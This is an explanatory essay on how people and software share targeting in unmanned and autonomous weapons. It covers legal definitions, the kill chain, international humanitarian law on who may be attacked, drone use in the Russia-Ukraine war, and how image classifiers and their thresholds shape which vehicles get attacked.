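# Human-machine teaming in unmanned weapons and the construction of targeting categories

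## Unmanned weapons, the targeting process and the law on who may be attacked

An unmanned weapon has no person on board and is either an armed vehicle or a munition that destroys itself in the attack. A person can steer it remotely, software can steer it, or the two can share the work and pass parts of it back and forth during a mission. This sharing is called human-machine teaming. Automation in weapons is much older than current AI. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships from incoming missiles, entered service in 1980, and it searches, tracks and fires without operator input during an engagement. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that armed forces have mostly used such systems against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning is now extending their use to more kinds of targets and more kinds of places.

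Every attack relies on a targeting category, a class of people or things that rules, records or software treat as open to attack, such as "tank" or "enemy radar". Someone defines the category beforehand, and a soldier or a program then applies it to whatever turns up. To understand any strike, we need to know who or what carried out each step and who defined the category applied in that step. The operator, who directs or supervises the weapon during the mission, has often had no part in defining the category. The commander who ordered the mission, an intelligence analyst or the developer who built the software may have defined it instead.

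### Kinds of system

"Drone" covers several kinds of machine. The operator of a remotely piloted drone controls the aircraft from somewhere else, finds the target on a screen and fires. Software may hold the course or steady the camera.

With automated terminal guidance, the operator picks the target and the weapon steers itself over the last stretch, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but each quadcopter had software that could correct its flight path after losing the signal.

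A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears, then dives and explodes. The term applies whether a person or the weapon itself picks the target. Operators largely piloted the earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only for the final dive. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, selects its own targets. As Sari describes it, the Harpy searches a set area for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of hostile signatures and attacks any match without further human confirmation. That makes it an autonomous weapon system, meaning one that selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it.

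A weapon's hardware does not always determine which kind it is. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator must still make the final decision on each target.

Decision-support systems propose, rank or display targets for people to approve, but apply no force themselves. The US military's Project Maven runs image recognition over drone video and satellite pictures to detect and classify objects. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks phone, imagery and location data to suggest targets to analysts. Sari distinguishes such systems from autonomous weapons by the human decision that comes between the software's output and any use of force, though he adds that this decision is sometimes mere confirmation. The distinction matters because most definitions of autonomous weapons,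 and the rules that states might base on them, exclude decision-support systems, however little the approving person does.

### The kill chain

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a possible target to checking the result of the attack. Suppose a tracked howitzer has been shelling a town from a wood.

1. Find: a reconnaissance drone films the wood, and an analyst or a program notices a vehicle under the trees.
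2. Fix: staff work out its exact position and establish that it is a howitzer and not, for instance, a tractor.
3. Track: the drone keeps the howitzer in view while it drives to a new firing position.
4. Target: a commander checks that the law and the rules of engagement allow an attack, considers the farmhouse nearby, picks a weapon and gives the order.
5. Engage: the weapon flies to the howitzer and hits it.
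6. Assess: the drone films the wreck, and staff decide whether to strike again.

NATO's version inserts "exploit", the gathering of intelligence from the strike, before "assess".

When an autonomous loitering munition does the same job, the commander approves an attack on howitzers of this type, inside this wood, for the next hour, and launches the weapon. The weapon then finds, fixes, tracks and engages a howitzer. Step 4 now comes first, and the commander completes it without knowing which howitzer the weapon will hit or whether the farmhouse will be near it.

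This short chain is for targets that turn up during operations. NATO uses a slower process for targets it knows about in advance. Sari describes it as a series of filters. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, first decides which sets of targets planners may consider. Analysts then identify and describe candidates, and reviewers check the intelligence and whether each candidate is a lawful target. The candidates then go onto a target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list. Staff rank the approved targets, and the crew must still positively identify the target before firing. Software already helps at every stage, from discovery to execution, but Sari knows of no system that runs the whole process.

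The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, introduced the term "critical functions" in 2014 for selecting a target and applying force to it. It wanted to separate automation that raises legal and ethical problems from automation that does not, such as navigation or self-diagnosis. In the howitzer example, force is applied at step 5, but selection is harder to place because the howitzer became a target gradually, somewhere between steps 1 and 4.

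### The ICRC and US definitions, and what "select" means

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention after activation. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) similarly defines it as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Both treat a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. The directive explicitly includes supervised weapons, and the ICRC counts supervised ship-defence guns.

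The two definitions share this core, but the ICRC's also describes how the weapon is triggered. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a generalised target profile, a set of features such as shape, heat or speed that represents a type of target. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. A landmine fits that description, and the ICRC calls mines unsophisticated autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's directive does not apply to them.

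The Department of Defense also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. The commander in the howitzer example approved a type of vehicle within an area and so did not select a target under the American definition, which makes the munition autonomous.

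In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call the shared core the "standard view". They consider it too broad for most purposes because it includes anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines that have existed for decades, but they concede that the breadth may be useful for setting basic norms.

The harder dispute is over the word "select". On a narrow reading, selecting means finding and picking out the particular object, which an autonomous weapon does alone. On a wide reading, it also includes choosing the category of target, so people always do part of it. Sari takes the wide view, arguing that to select is to choose between alternatives by some criterion, and that people supply the criterion. He would define autonomous weapons by how the operator and the system divide the work. On his account, a mine does not select targets, because it reacts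 to whatever sets it off without comparing candidates. The wide reading is closer to how armed forces actually choose targets, but it makes it harder to say which weapons count as autonomous, because nearly every weapon involves some mixture of human and machine selection.

On 4 September 2026 a UN group of governmental experts, meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted by consensus a report that gives a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons as systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by the person operating them. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair recorded two understandings before the group adopted the text. The first is that the test is what a system is capable of, whatever its designers intended. Lundgren and Wood object that debris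 from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, so a weapon built only to hit objects is also "capable of" causing death. The second is that a system falls outside the class if the attackers themselves determined the specific group of targets, such as one formation they had identified, but not if they gave it a category to search within. This closely matches the American line. The text is not binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal nature open.

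The difference between a group and a category can become hard to see during a mission. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected. The directive, which the White House has told the Pentagon to update, does not resolve this.

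In a real case, it can be even harder to tell whether the operators or the software chose the target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India, drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone towards the gas station and that onboard image recognition then apparently chose the object to hit, probably the propane tanks. This assessment is based on accounts from Ukrainian officials and drone specialists and on recovered wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. If the operators had already chosen the gas station as their target, the software only refined the aim point, which is terminal guidance. If they had chosen only an area, the software selected the target. Whether the gas station was a lawful target is a separate question.

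### The law on targets

International humanitarian law governs that last point. Its first rule, distinction, requires parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, sets out most of the rules below. Some states, including Turkey, have not joined it, but customary law binds them on many of the same points.

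An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars generally qualify by nature. Other objects qualify only temporarily, such as the ICRC's examples of a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective while it does so and a civilian object afterwards, though its shape and engine heat may be the same.

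A person's status can depend on things that a camera doesn't record, such as intention. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he steals them to sell, but if he steals them to help the enemy, he is directly participating and soldiers may attack him, even though the theft looks the same in both cases.

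Combatants are lawful targets until they are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. Surrender is hard to recognise because states have never agreed on a sign for it. France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same sensor data as one about to shoulder a rifle and fire. A wounded man may lie still, or wave incoherently from pain. A soldier's status can change within seconds, so someone correctly identified as an enemy soldier may no longer be a lawful target when the weapon strikes.

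If doubt remains, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that a person is a civilian, and that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not a military objective. The attacker needs enough indications to the contrary before striking.

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A howitzer parked beside a farmhouse is still a military objective, but attacking it there may be unlawful. The rules on precautions also require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one.

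The ICRC and Sari disagree about when attackers must verify a target that the weapon finds for itself. The ICRC holds that the law addresses people, who can make their assessments only before activating the weapon. The user must therefore be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC concludes that states should limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature and should ban those that target people. Sari argues that verification concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can complete it until that person or object is known. Part of it remains to be done after launch, when only the machine can do it. On this reading, the proportionality assessment is also incomplete at launch, because it presupposes a verified target.

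Sari's reading fits the wording of the duty better, since the duty is to verify the target of an attack, not a class of possible targets. But it also relies more on the software, and the ICRC denies that machines can make legal assessments at all. The choice between the two readings matters less for a type of submarine than for the utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A commander who sends a weapon against one type of submarine can foresee fairly well what it will hit an hour later, because merchant ships have different signatures. A weapon sent against the trucks may just as easily find a similar truck full of fleeing civilians.

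## How work is divided between operators and machines

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes the armed drones that the United States flew after the attacks of September 2001 as tools, because they did nothing without an explicit instruction from a remote operator. In a human-machine team, the operator and the software each do part of the job, and the division changes during the mission. For example, a fighter pilot might send an uncrewed jet ahead to search a valley. When the jet detects two radars, the pilot tells it to avoid one and watch the other. If the radio link then fails, the jet continues the search under rules that the pilot set earlier.

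Armies and academics define teaming differently. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, discuss a definition that requires a goal neither people nor machines could reach alone. They object that this would exclude driving, since people and software can each drive alone. The Australian Army's definition has nearly the same condition. The British definition refers to the "effective integration" of people, AI and robotics into warfighting systems, which could cover almost any modern weapon. The US Department of Defense has no strict definition.

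Another academic definition requires each side to make up for the other's limitations. Walker-Munro and Assaad apply it to a missile-armed drone abroad, monitored by an operator at home. The drone and the operator pursue the same targets, but they think "supervision" describes the relationship better, because a supervisor watches a machine work and steps in to correct or stop it. Their own definition emphasises two-way communication, in which the machine displays sensor data or the likely effects of a weapon and the person sends back commands. That alone doesn't distinguish teams from tools, because the pilot of an ordinary remotely controlled drone also receives video and sends commands. A better test is whether the work can be redivided during the mission.

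One objection to the word "team" is that it implies that machines have agency. Unlike a human teammate, a drone cannot understand the goal, refuse an order or take the blame. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman, interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes onboard AI as a computing system that compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. A commander who thinks of such a drone as a teammate may expect it to notice that a truck is full of refugees, even though its developers trained it only to find trucks.

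Van Diggelen and colleagues do compare machines to human team members, but they assign all moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values, to people. On their account, a machine may carry out a moral decision that someone has already made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship its crew aimed at. It is less clear whether this describes a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain acoustic signature, or an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They concede that no clear boundary exists and that experts must judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders. The objection is right about agency, but teaming can work without it as long as there is a list of tasks and a rule for whether the operator or the machine does each one and when a task passes from one to the other.

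### Loops and levels

The usual terms for human involvement refer to a decision loop. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only after that person approves the particular attack. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. With people out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack once the weapon is active.

These terms describe when a person can intervene, but not what that person knows. A person's approval of an attack is only as good as the information behind it. Walker-Munro and Assaad imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy because uncrewed sensor drones assessed its vehicles as military, when it was carrying refugees. The pilot was in the loop and fired the weapon, but the error came from the drones, which had misread their data. They conclude that a human in the loop "is no safeguard against failure", which is a little too strong,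 since a pilot who looked at the convoy might sometimes catch the mistake.

Engineers use a finer scale, based on the ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished in a 1978 report on undersea robots. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests an action, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that designers should set a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

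Ukraine's drone industry shows why one level of autonomy isn't enough to describe a whole system. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, companies develop perception, target recognition, navigation and the final approach as separate functions. They sell these in modules that fit many kinds of drone, as well as gun turrets on ground vehicles. One drone might therefore fly itself to an area, pick out vehicles and wait for an operator's approval. An operator might fly another by hand and leave only the last few seconds to software. "Semi-autonomous" could describe both, though software finds the target in the first case and a person finds it in the second.

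The hardware doesn't determine the level of autonomy either, as Anduril's Altius drones show. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum worries that armed forces write rules for equipment when they acquire it, but a software update a week later might greatly extend what it can do.

Dynamic task allocation means changing the division of work between operator and machine during a mission. The software might take over steering if the radio link is lost, or an operator who spots something odd might take back control. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider such changes essential to teaming, but they warn against handing people tasks they cannot do. They compare this to a self-driving car that suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult motorway traffic. The driver has no time to understand the situation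 and then takes the blame for the crash. An operator who gets control of a drone two seconds before impact is in a similar position.

### One attack, four divisions of work

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy an armoured carrier that brings ammunition along a forest road behind enemy lines. It uses a small one-way attack drone with a camera, and it can divide the work between the operator and the drone in four ways.

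With manual piloting, the operator flies the drone by its video feed, spots the carrier, decides to attack it and steers until impact. The operator sees only what the camera shows at that moment. The operator can turn the drone away until just before impact, provided the radio link works. If jamming cuts the link, the drone will probably miss or crash.

With terminal guidance, the operator also finds and chooses the carrier, but then marks it on the screen and lets the software steer. At 20 metres per second, a drone that locks on from 500 metres away takes 25 seconds to arrive. If the link holds and the design allows it, the operator can watch and abort during that time. If the link fails, the attack continues on the basis of what the operator saw from 500 metres, even if the crew has since climbed out with their hands up. If the carrier disappears behind trees, the software may lock on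 to a different vehicle and attack a target the operator did not choose.

When the operator supervises with a veto, the software searches the road, selects a vehicle and shows it to the operator, who has perhaps ten seconds to reject it. The attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing, even if they were looking at another screen. The operator may see only a cropped picture and a label, without having watched the road beforehand, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. The last chance to stop the attack comes when the ten seconds run out, or later if the drone still accepts an abort command. The designers must also decide what the drone does if the link breaks before the time is up. If it cancels the attack, the enemy can protect the vehicle by jamming the signal, but if it attacks anyway, jamming removes the operator's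 veto.

In the remaining arrangement, the one from the howitzer example, the operator sets an area, a time and a target class before launch (this stretch of road, the next forty minutes, armoured carriers), and the software chooses the object. The operator can look at maps and reconnaissance pictures, but these show the road as it was before launch. Unless the drone can receive a recall signal, the operator cannot stop the attack after launch. If the enemy also uses this model of carrier as an ambulance, the three settings do not exclude the ambulances.

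In van Diggelen and colleagues' terms, these arrangements differ in their mix of real-time control, which people exercise when the moral problem arises, and prior control, which they exercise beforehand. Real-time control can draw on the latest information but may leave little time to think, while prior control allows more thought but relies on information that may be out of date by the time of the attack. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes. That is sensible advice for the brigade, but operators can make last-minute changes only if the link is working.

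### What armed forces use now

Soldiers call terminal guidance "last-mile autonomy", and both Russia and Ukraine now use it routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In November 2025, a Ukrainian operator selected a probable Russian tank, and the drone steered itself into the target after losing the link. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame, who describes the strike in Salon, writes that nobody has reliable figures for how many drones with such functions are in use, but that they seem to be a small share of the millions deployed.

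In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence stated in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Without the starting number, this official claim is little help in estimating the share of all strikes that use AI guidance. Figures from 2024 give a rough idea of the starting point. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, equal to about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones it produced, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

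The reported gains in accuracy explain the interest in autonomous guidance. The Decoder, summarising CSIS's interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, gives hit rates of 10 to 20 percent without it and 70 to 80 percent with it, so one or two drones could achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module, claims a smaller, two- to fivefold improvement. Both estimates come at least partly from people who make or sell the technology, but both indicate a large effect.

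Ukraine's September trials suggest that the operator's part is shrinking further. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) reports that drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it. Each team had up to three attempts, and the pilots took their hands off the controller when the drone acquired the vehicle. In ordinary last-mile autonomy the operator designates the vehicle, but here the drone had to detect and acquire it independently. This may make little difference on an empty test range with only one vehicle to find, but on a road with ten vehicles it determines which one the drone hits.

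The ministry says that a human still makes the decision to strike. That may well be true, but a person decided to launch an attack in all four divisions of work above, so we can't tell from the ministry's statement whether the person chose the vehicle.

The V2U is a Russian drone that reportedly entered service in early 2025. McAuliffe writes that its systems are set up to select and attack targets without an operator after launch. Ukrainian specialists who examined recovered V2Us found a small Nvidia computer suited to running AI software, and the variants recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest operator control. The missing equipment is good evidence that nobody could steer those drones or veto their attacks in flight, but weaker evidence that they selected their own targets, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need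 a radio link either. Determining whether they did requires examining the software, and most of the analysis so far has come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

Claims about Ukraine's own drones are harder to assess. According to a report published on 10 June 2026, Ukrainian forces tested ten drones in a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar, apparently in mid-2024. The drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human input in the final decision. The claim currently rests on one person's account. Small Wars Journal traces it to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. McAuliffe mentions reports that the drones were preprogrammed, so it is unclear whether they selected any targets themselves. If the program already contained the soldiers' positions, people had chosen the targets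 before launch.

According to McAuliffe, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a drone in occupied Crimea that chooses targets autonomously and has no radio connection to a pilot. He gave no date for the strikes and said that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. His claim is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official position, as reported by Small Wars Journal, that it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. McAuliffe writes that the ministry's rules require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage, but this can't be right if it covers guidance, because the ministry tests and promotes AI for that stage. Russia's stated position is looser. Its officials define human control mainly as the ability to alter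 or deactivate a system and to limit its targets, and they do not insist that a person verify each target.

Some Ukrainian drones in regular use may already search an assigned area for a category of target. In Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, analysts say that Hornet drones can identify and track targets autonomously after operators launch them towards a designated area. The analysts are outside experts, and their descriptions leave unclear whether an operator approves the final attack. Their account also doesn't fit CSIS's finding, as The Decoder reports it, that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield handled every step from identifying a target to striking it. But the procurement data in The Decoder's summary end in 2024, and practice may have changed since.

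A Swedish trial in the winter of 2026 shows more clearly how people and software can share the choice of target. A drone from BAE Systems Bofors, running software from the start-up Scaleout, detected several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance and completed the mission in under 320 seconds. A person pressed a button to start the mission, and a pilot stood by as a failsafe. The drone also "relied on a human-drawn map" to pick and strike its target, according to the full title of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

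People had also set the mission's parameters in advance, with an armoured engineering vehicle as the target, so the software's ranking applied their preference. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes this as onboard logic that selects targets based on "mission requirements" and current data about its surroundings, and claims full autonomy without a continuous radio link. The trial supports that claim for one vehicle in a prepared test. According to Tom's Hardware, the trial had not led to an official NATO procurement order or combat use.

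The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters, come closest to a team in which the division of work changes. Hindustan Times reports that the Air Force ordered two models into production on 17 June 2026, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, and wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By late September it had received its first two aircraft for experiments, which it described as semi-autonomous. In October, according to the Air Force, the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave a YFQ-44A high-level tactical directions in flight, and its software carried them out. The YFQ-44A has also switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-air, so the division of work can vary even within one model.

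Small Wars Journal describes the programme's approach as "compliance by design". Engineers are meant to build legal and operational limits into the aircraft from the start, and people are meant to keep the decision to use force while software takes over more of the sensing and coordination. A flight in which software follows a pilot's directions shows that pilot and software can cooperate, but it doesn't test how they would share the decision in an attack.

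### Why human decisions move earlier

Jamming is the main reason work shifts from operators to machines in Ukraine. It prevents the operator from steering the drone at the end of its flight, when they would see the target best. If the operator can't make a decision then, someone has to make it earlier or leave it to the software. One expert told UNN that an operator could first guide a drone to the target area, and the drone would then search on its own if contact failed. He thought complete autonomy had serious limits, because a navigation error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

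Armies can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. Russia moved first to large-scale use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and in 2025 it began using networks of drones that relay one another's radio signals. Both let the operator keep watching and steering the drone. But Hindustan Times points out that a drone without any link gives off no control signal that could reveal where its operator is. An army might therefore give up the link even where jamming is weak.

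Speed can have the same effect. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention defence against hypersonic missiles, where a person steering by hand would be too slow. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes a milder case, Ukraine's use of interceptors against Russian attack drones. A person selects the incoming drone and authorises the interception, and software flies the interceptor into it. The human decision comes only a little earlier, and a person still picks the target. Automating the flight frees the operator to deal with more attackers, which matters because the enemy can send more drones than a crew could intercept by hand.

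Armies also want each operator to handle more drones. Janes quotes Gundbert Scherf, a co-founder of the German defence company Helsing, as saying that a project to plan reconnaissance and strike missions for swarms aims for "less operators and more drones". In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, though nobody has independently verified the claim. More drones per operator leaves less time to review each target. If one operator supervises ten drones and each proposes a target once a minute, the operator has six seconds per target and no time to monitor the drones between decisions. With 200 drones, the operator has 0.3 seconds per target. To manage this, the operator can slow the drones down, approve targets in batches or set the conditions before launch.

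Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough target area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as they found them. He said developers had trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. If no operator reviews the individual targets, the people who chose and labelled that footage have more influence over what a Hornet hits than the soldier who launches it.

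## How software recognises a target

A drone's camera records a military truck only as pixels, a patch of colour and shadow. Before software can search for such trucks, someone has to describe them in terms a sensor can measure. That description, called the target profile, is the set of sensor readings that make a weapon apply force.

Defence companies and UN delegates already used the term "target profile" when Richard Moyes examined it at length in *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons. Moyes separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from those that apply it to a "what". An artillery crew chooses a place and a time, and the shell lands there regardless of what it will hit. Soldiers who lay a mine or launch a Harpy choose a kind of thing to hit, and a sensor reading later determines the place and time. The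 ICRC has since included the same idea in its definition of autonomous weapons.

### Profile, intended target and legal category

A landmine's profile can differ from what its users want to hit. In Moyes's example, an anti-personnel mine explodes under anything that presses on it with more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything above 150 kilograms. Soldiers lay anti-personnel mines to hit enemy soldiers, but children, goats and tractors also weigh more than 10 kilograms. Moyes concludes that a profile always approximates what people intend, and that unintended results become more likely the longer a weapon is active and the more things it encounters.

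The law sets a third boundary, which may match neither the profile nor the intention. The brigade that wants to destroy an armoured carrier on a forest road might use a drone with a profile for that model. A carrier full of ammunition matches the profile, the commander wants to hit it, and the law allows the attack. The same model used as an ambulance also matches the profile, but the law protects it and the commander does not want to hit it. The drone would attack the ambulance even if its classifier never mistook another vehicle for this model. A civilian van that soldiers have requisitioned to reach the front is a lawful target, but the drone would fly past it because it does not match the profile.

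Profiles also differ in how many unintended things match them and in how easily people can work out what those things are. The Harpy's profile is narrow and easy to understand, because an engineer can write down the frequency and pulse pattern of a particular air-defence radar, and few civilian devices emit anything similar. A mine's profile is just as easy to understand but very broad. A profile based on engine heat is also very broad, and Moyes uses it to show why commanders must know what else will match. If developers test such a weapon only on armoured vehicles and tell the commander that it attacks armoured vehicles, the commander won't learn that it also attacks buses.

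A learned image class may be quite narrow, but nobody can list in advance everything that will match it, because a program derives the distinguishing features from examples that developers supply. These features are also less closely tied to military use than a radar signal is. An air-defence radar emits its signal to find aircraft, which is what makes it worth attacking, whereas the shape of a truck has little to do with whether it carries soldiers or refugees.

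### From labelled pictures to a match

Suppose a company wants to build a classifier for armoured vehicles in the brigade's sector. Its staff first choose the classes, perhaps "tank", "armoured carrier", "truck" and "background". No class covers combine harvesters, so the software will assign them to one of these four, and developers who never thought of harvesters won't know which. Digi24's *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, a Romanian account of the New York Times investigation into the Zaporizhzhia strike, mentions "river", "military truck" and "person" as classes that software can learn from thousands of images. A camera can record everything that makes something a river, but classifying something as a "military truck" also involves a judgement about who is using it.

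Labellers then draw a box around each vehicle in the pictures and assign it to a class. They have to decide what to do with burnt-out wrecks, carriers half hidden by trees and carriers with a red cross on the side. If they label the ambulance "armoured carrier", the label is correct, but it also trains the software to match ambulances. The selection of pictures matters too. A company with thousands of hours of film of enemy equipment but very little of local farm traffic gives its software few examples of the vehicles it most needs to leave alone.

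During training, a program uses a large set of adjustable numbers to turn each picture into a score for each class. It compares the scores with the labels, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error and repeats this many times. Developers can treat a missed carrier and a wrongly flagged bus as equally bad errors, or penalise one more heavily. But they don't write the rule that separates carriers from buses, and they usually can't work it out from the numbers afterwards. Moyes points out that the false positives of such software may not resemble the target in any way that people would notice, so a commander can't predict them by imagining what looks like a carrier.

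Developers next test the classifier on pictures kept out of its training, and someone sets a threshold, the score above which the software treats a picture as a match. Lowering the threshold catches more carriers but also mistakes more buses for carriers. In practice no setting eliminates both missed carriers and misidentified buses, so whoever chooses the threshold decides how many civilian vehicles to put at risk for each additional carrier. It may look like a technical setting, and the commander may never learn its value. People who do see the score can misread it, because a score of 0.9 means that the picture fits the learned pattern well, not that the vehicle has a 90% chance of being an enemy carrier.

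The software scores many frames a second. Someone has already decided whether one frame above the threshold is enough or the vehicle must match for several seconds, which vehicle the drone attacks if two match, and what it does if none matches before the battery runs low. The commander chooses the area and time last, after these settings are fixed. Sari expects autonomous weapons to handle mainly the final matching in the field, because a drone has far less processing capacity than a headquarters. A small drone without a radio link can't check its match against last night's intelligence reports or send an operator a query about why a carrier is parked outside a hospital.

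### Why the same classifier can be right in one place and wrong in another

Suppose 10,000 vehicles use the roads in an area behind the front, and 100 of them are military. A classifier that detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 95 military vehicles and 198 civilian ones, so about 32% of its 293 flags are right. If a one-way drone attacks the first vehicle it flags, and is equally likely to come across any of the vehicles, it will hit a civilian vehicle about two times out of three.

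If the army uses the same software nearer the front, where 5,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are military, and the error rates stay the same, the software correctly flags 4,750 vehicles and wrongly flags 100. About 98% of the flags are then right. In general, if *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). A laboratory can estimate *d* and *f*, but *p* varies by road and time of day.

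The last row below shows the area behind the front with a stricter threshold, assuming that it lowers detection to 80% and false positives to 0.2%.

| Military vehicles among 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right | All vehicles classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% | 98.0% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% | 96.5% |
| 100, stricter threshold | 80 | 20 | 80% | 99.6% |

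The right-hand column gives overall accuracy, a common way to summarise a classifier. Accuracy is higher in the first row than in the second, although an attack based on a flag in the first row is far more likely to hit a civilian. Software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate behind the front. The stricter threshold helps a great deal, but a fifth of the flags are still wrong and the software misses 20 military vehicles, which an army may not accept.

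A commander therefore needs to know about the traffic as well as the test results. Moyes makes this point about the engine-heat weapon, whose chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. The ICRC's legal view is that sending an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if users can reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. The ICRC also considers it indiscriminate to activate the weapon without knowing what else could trigger it.

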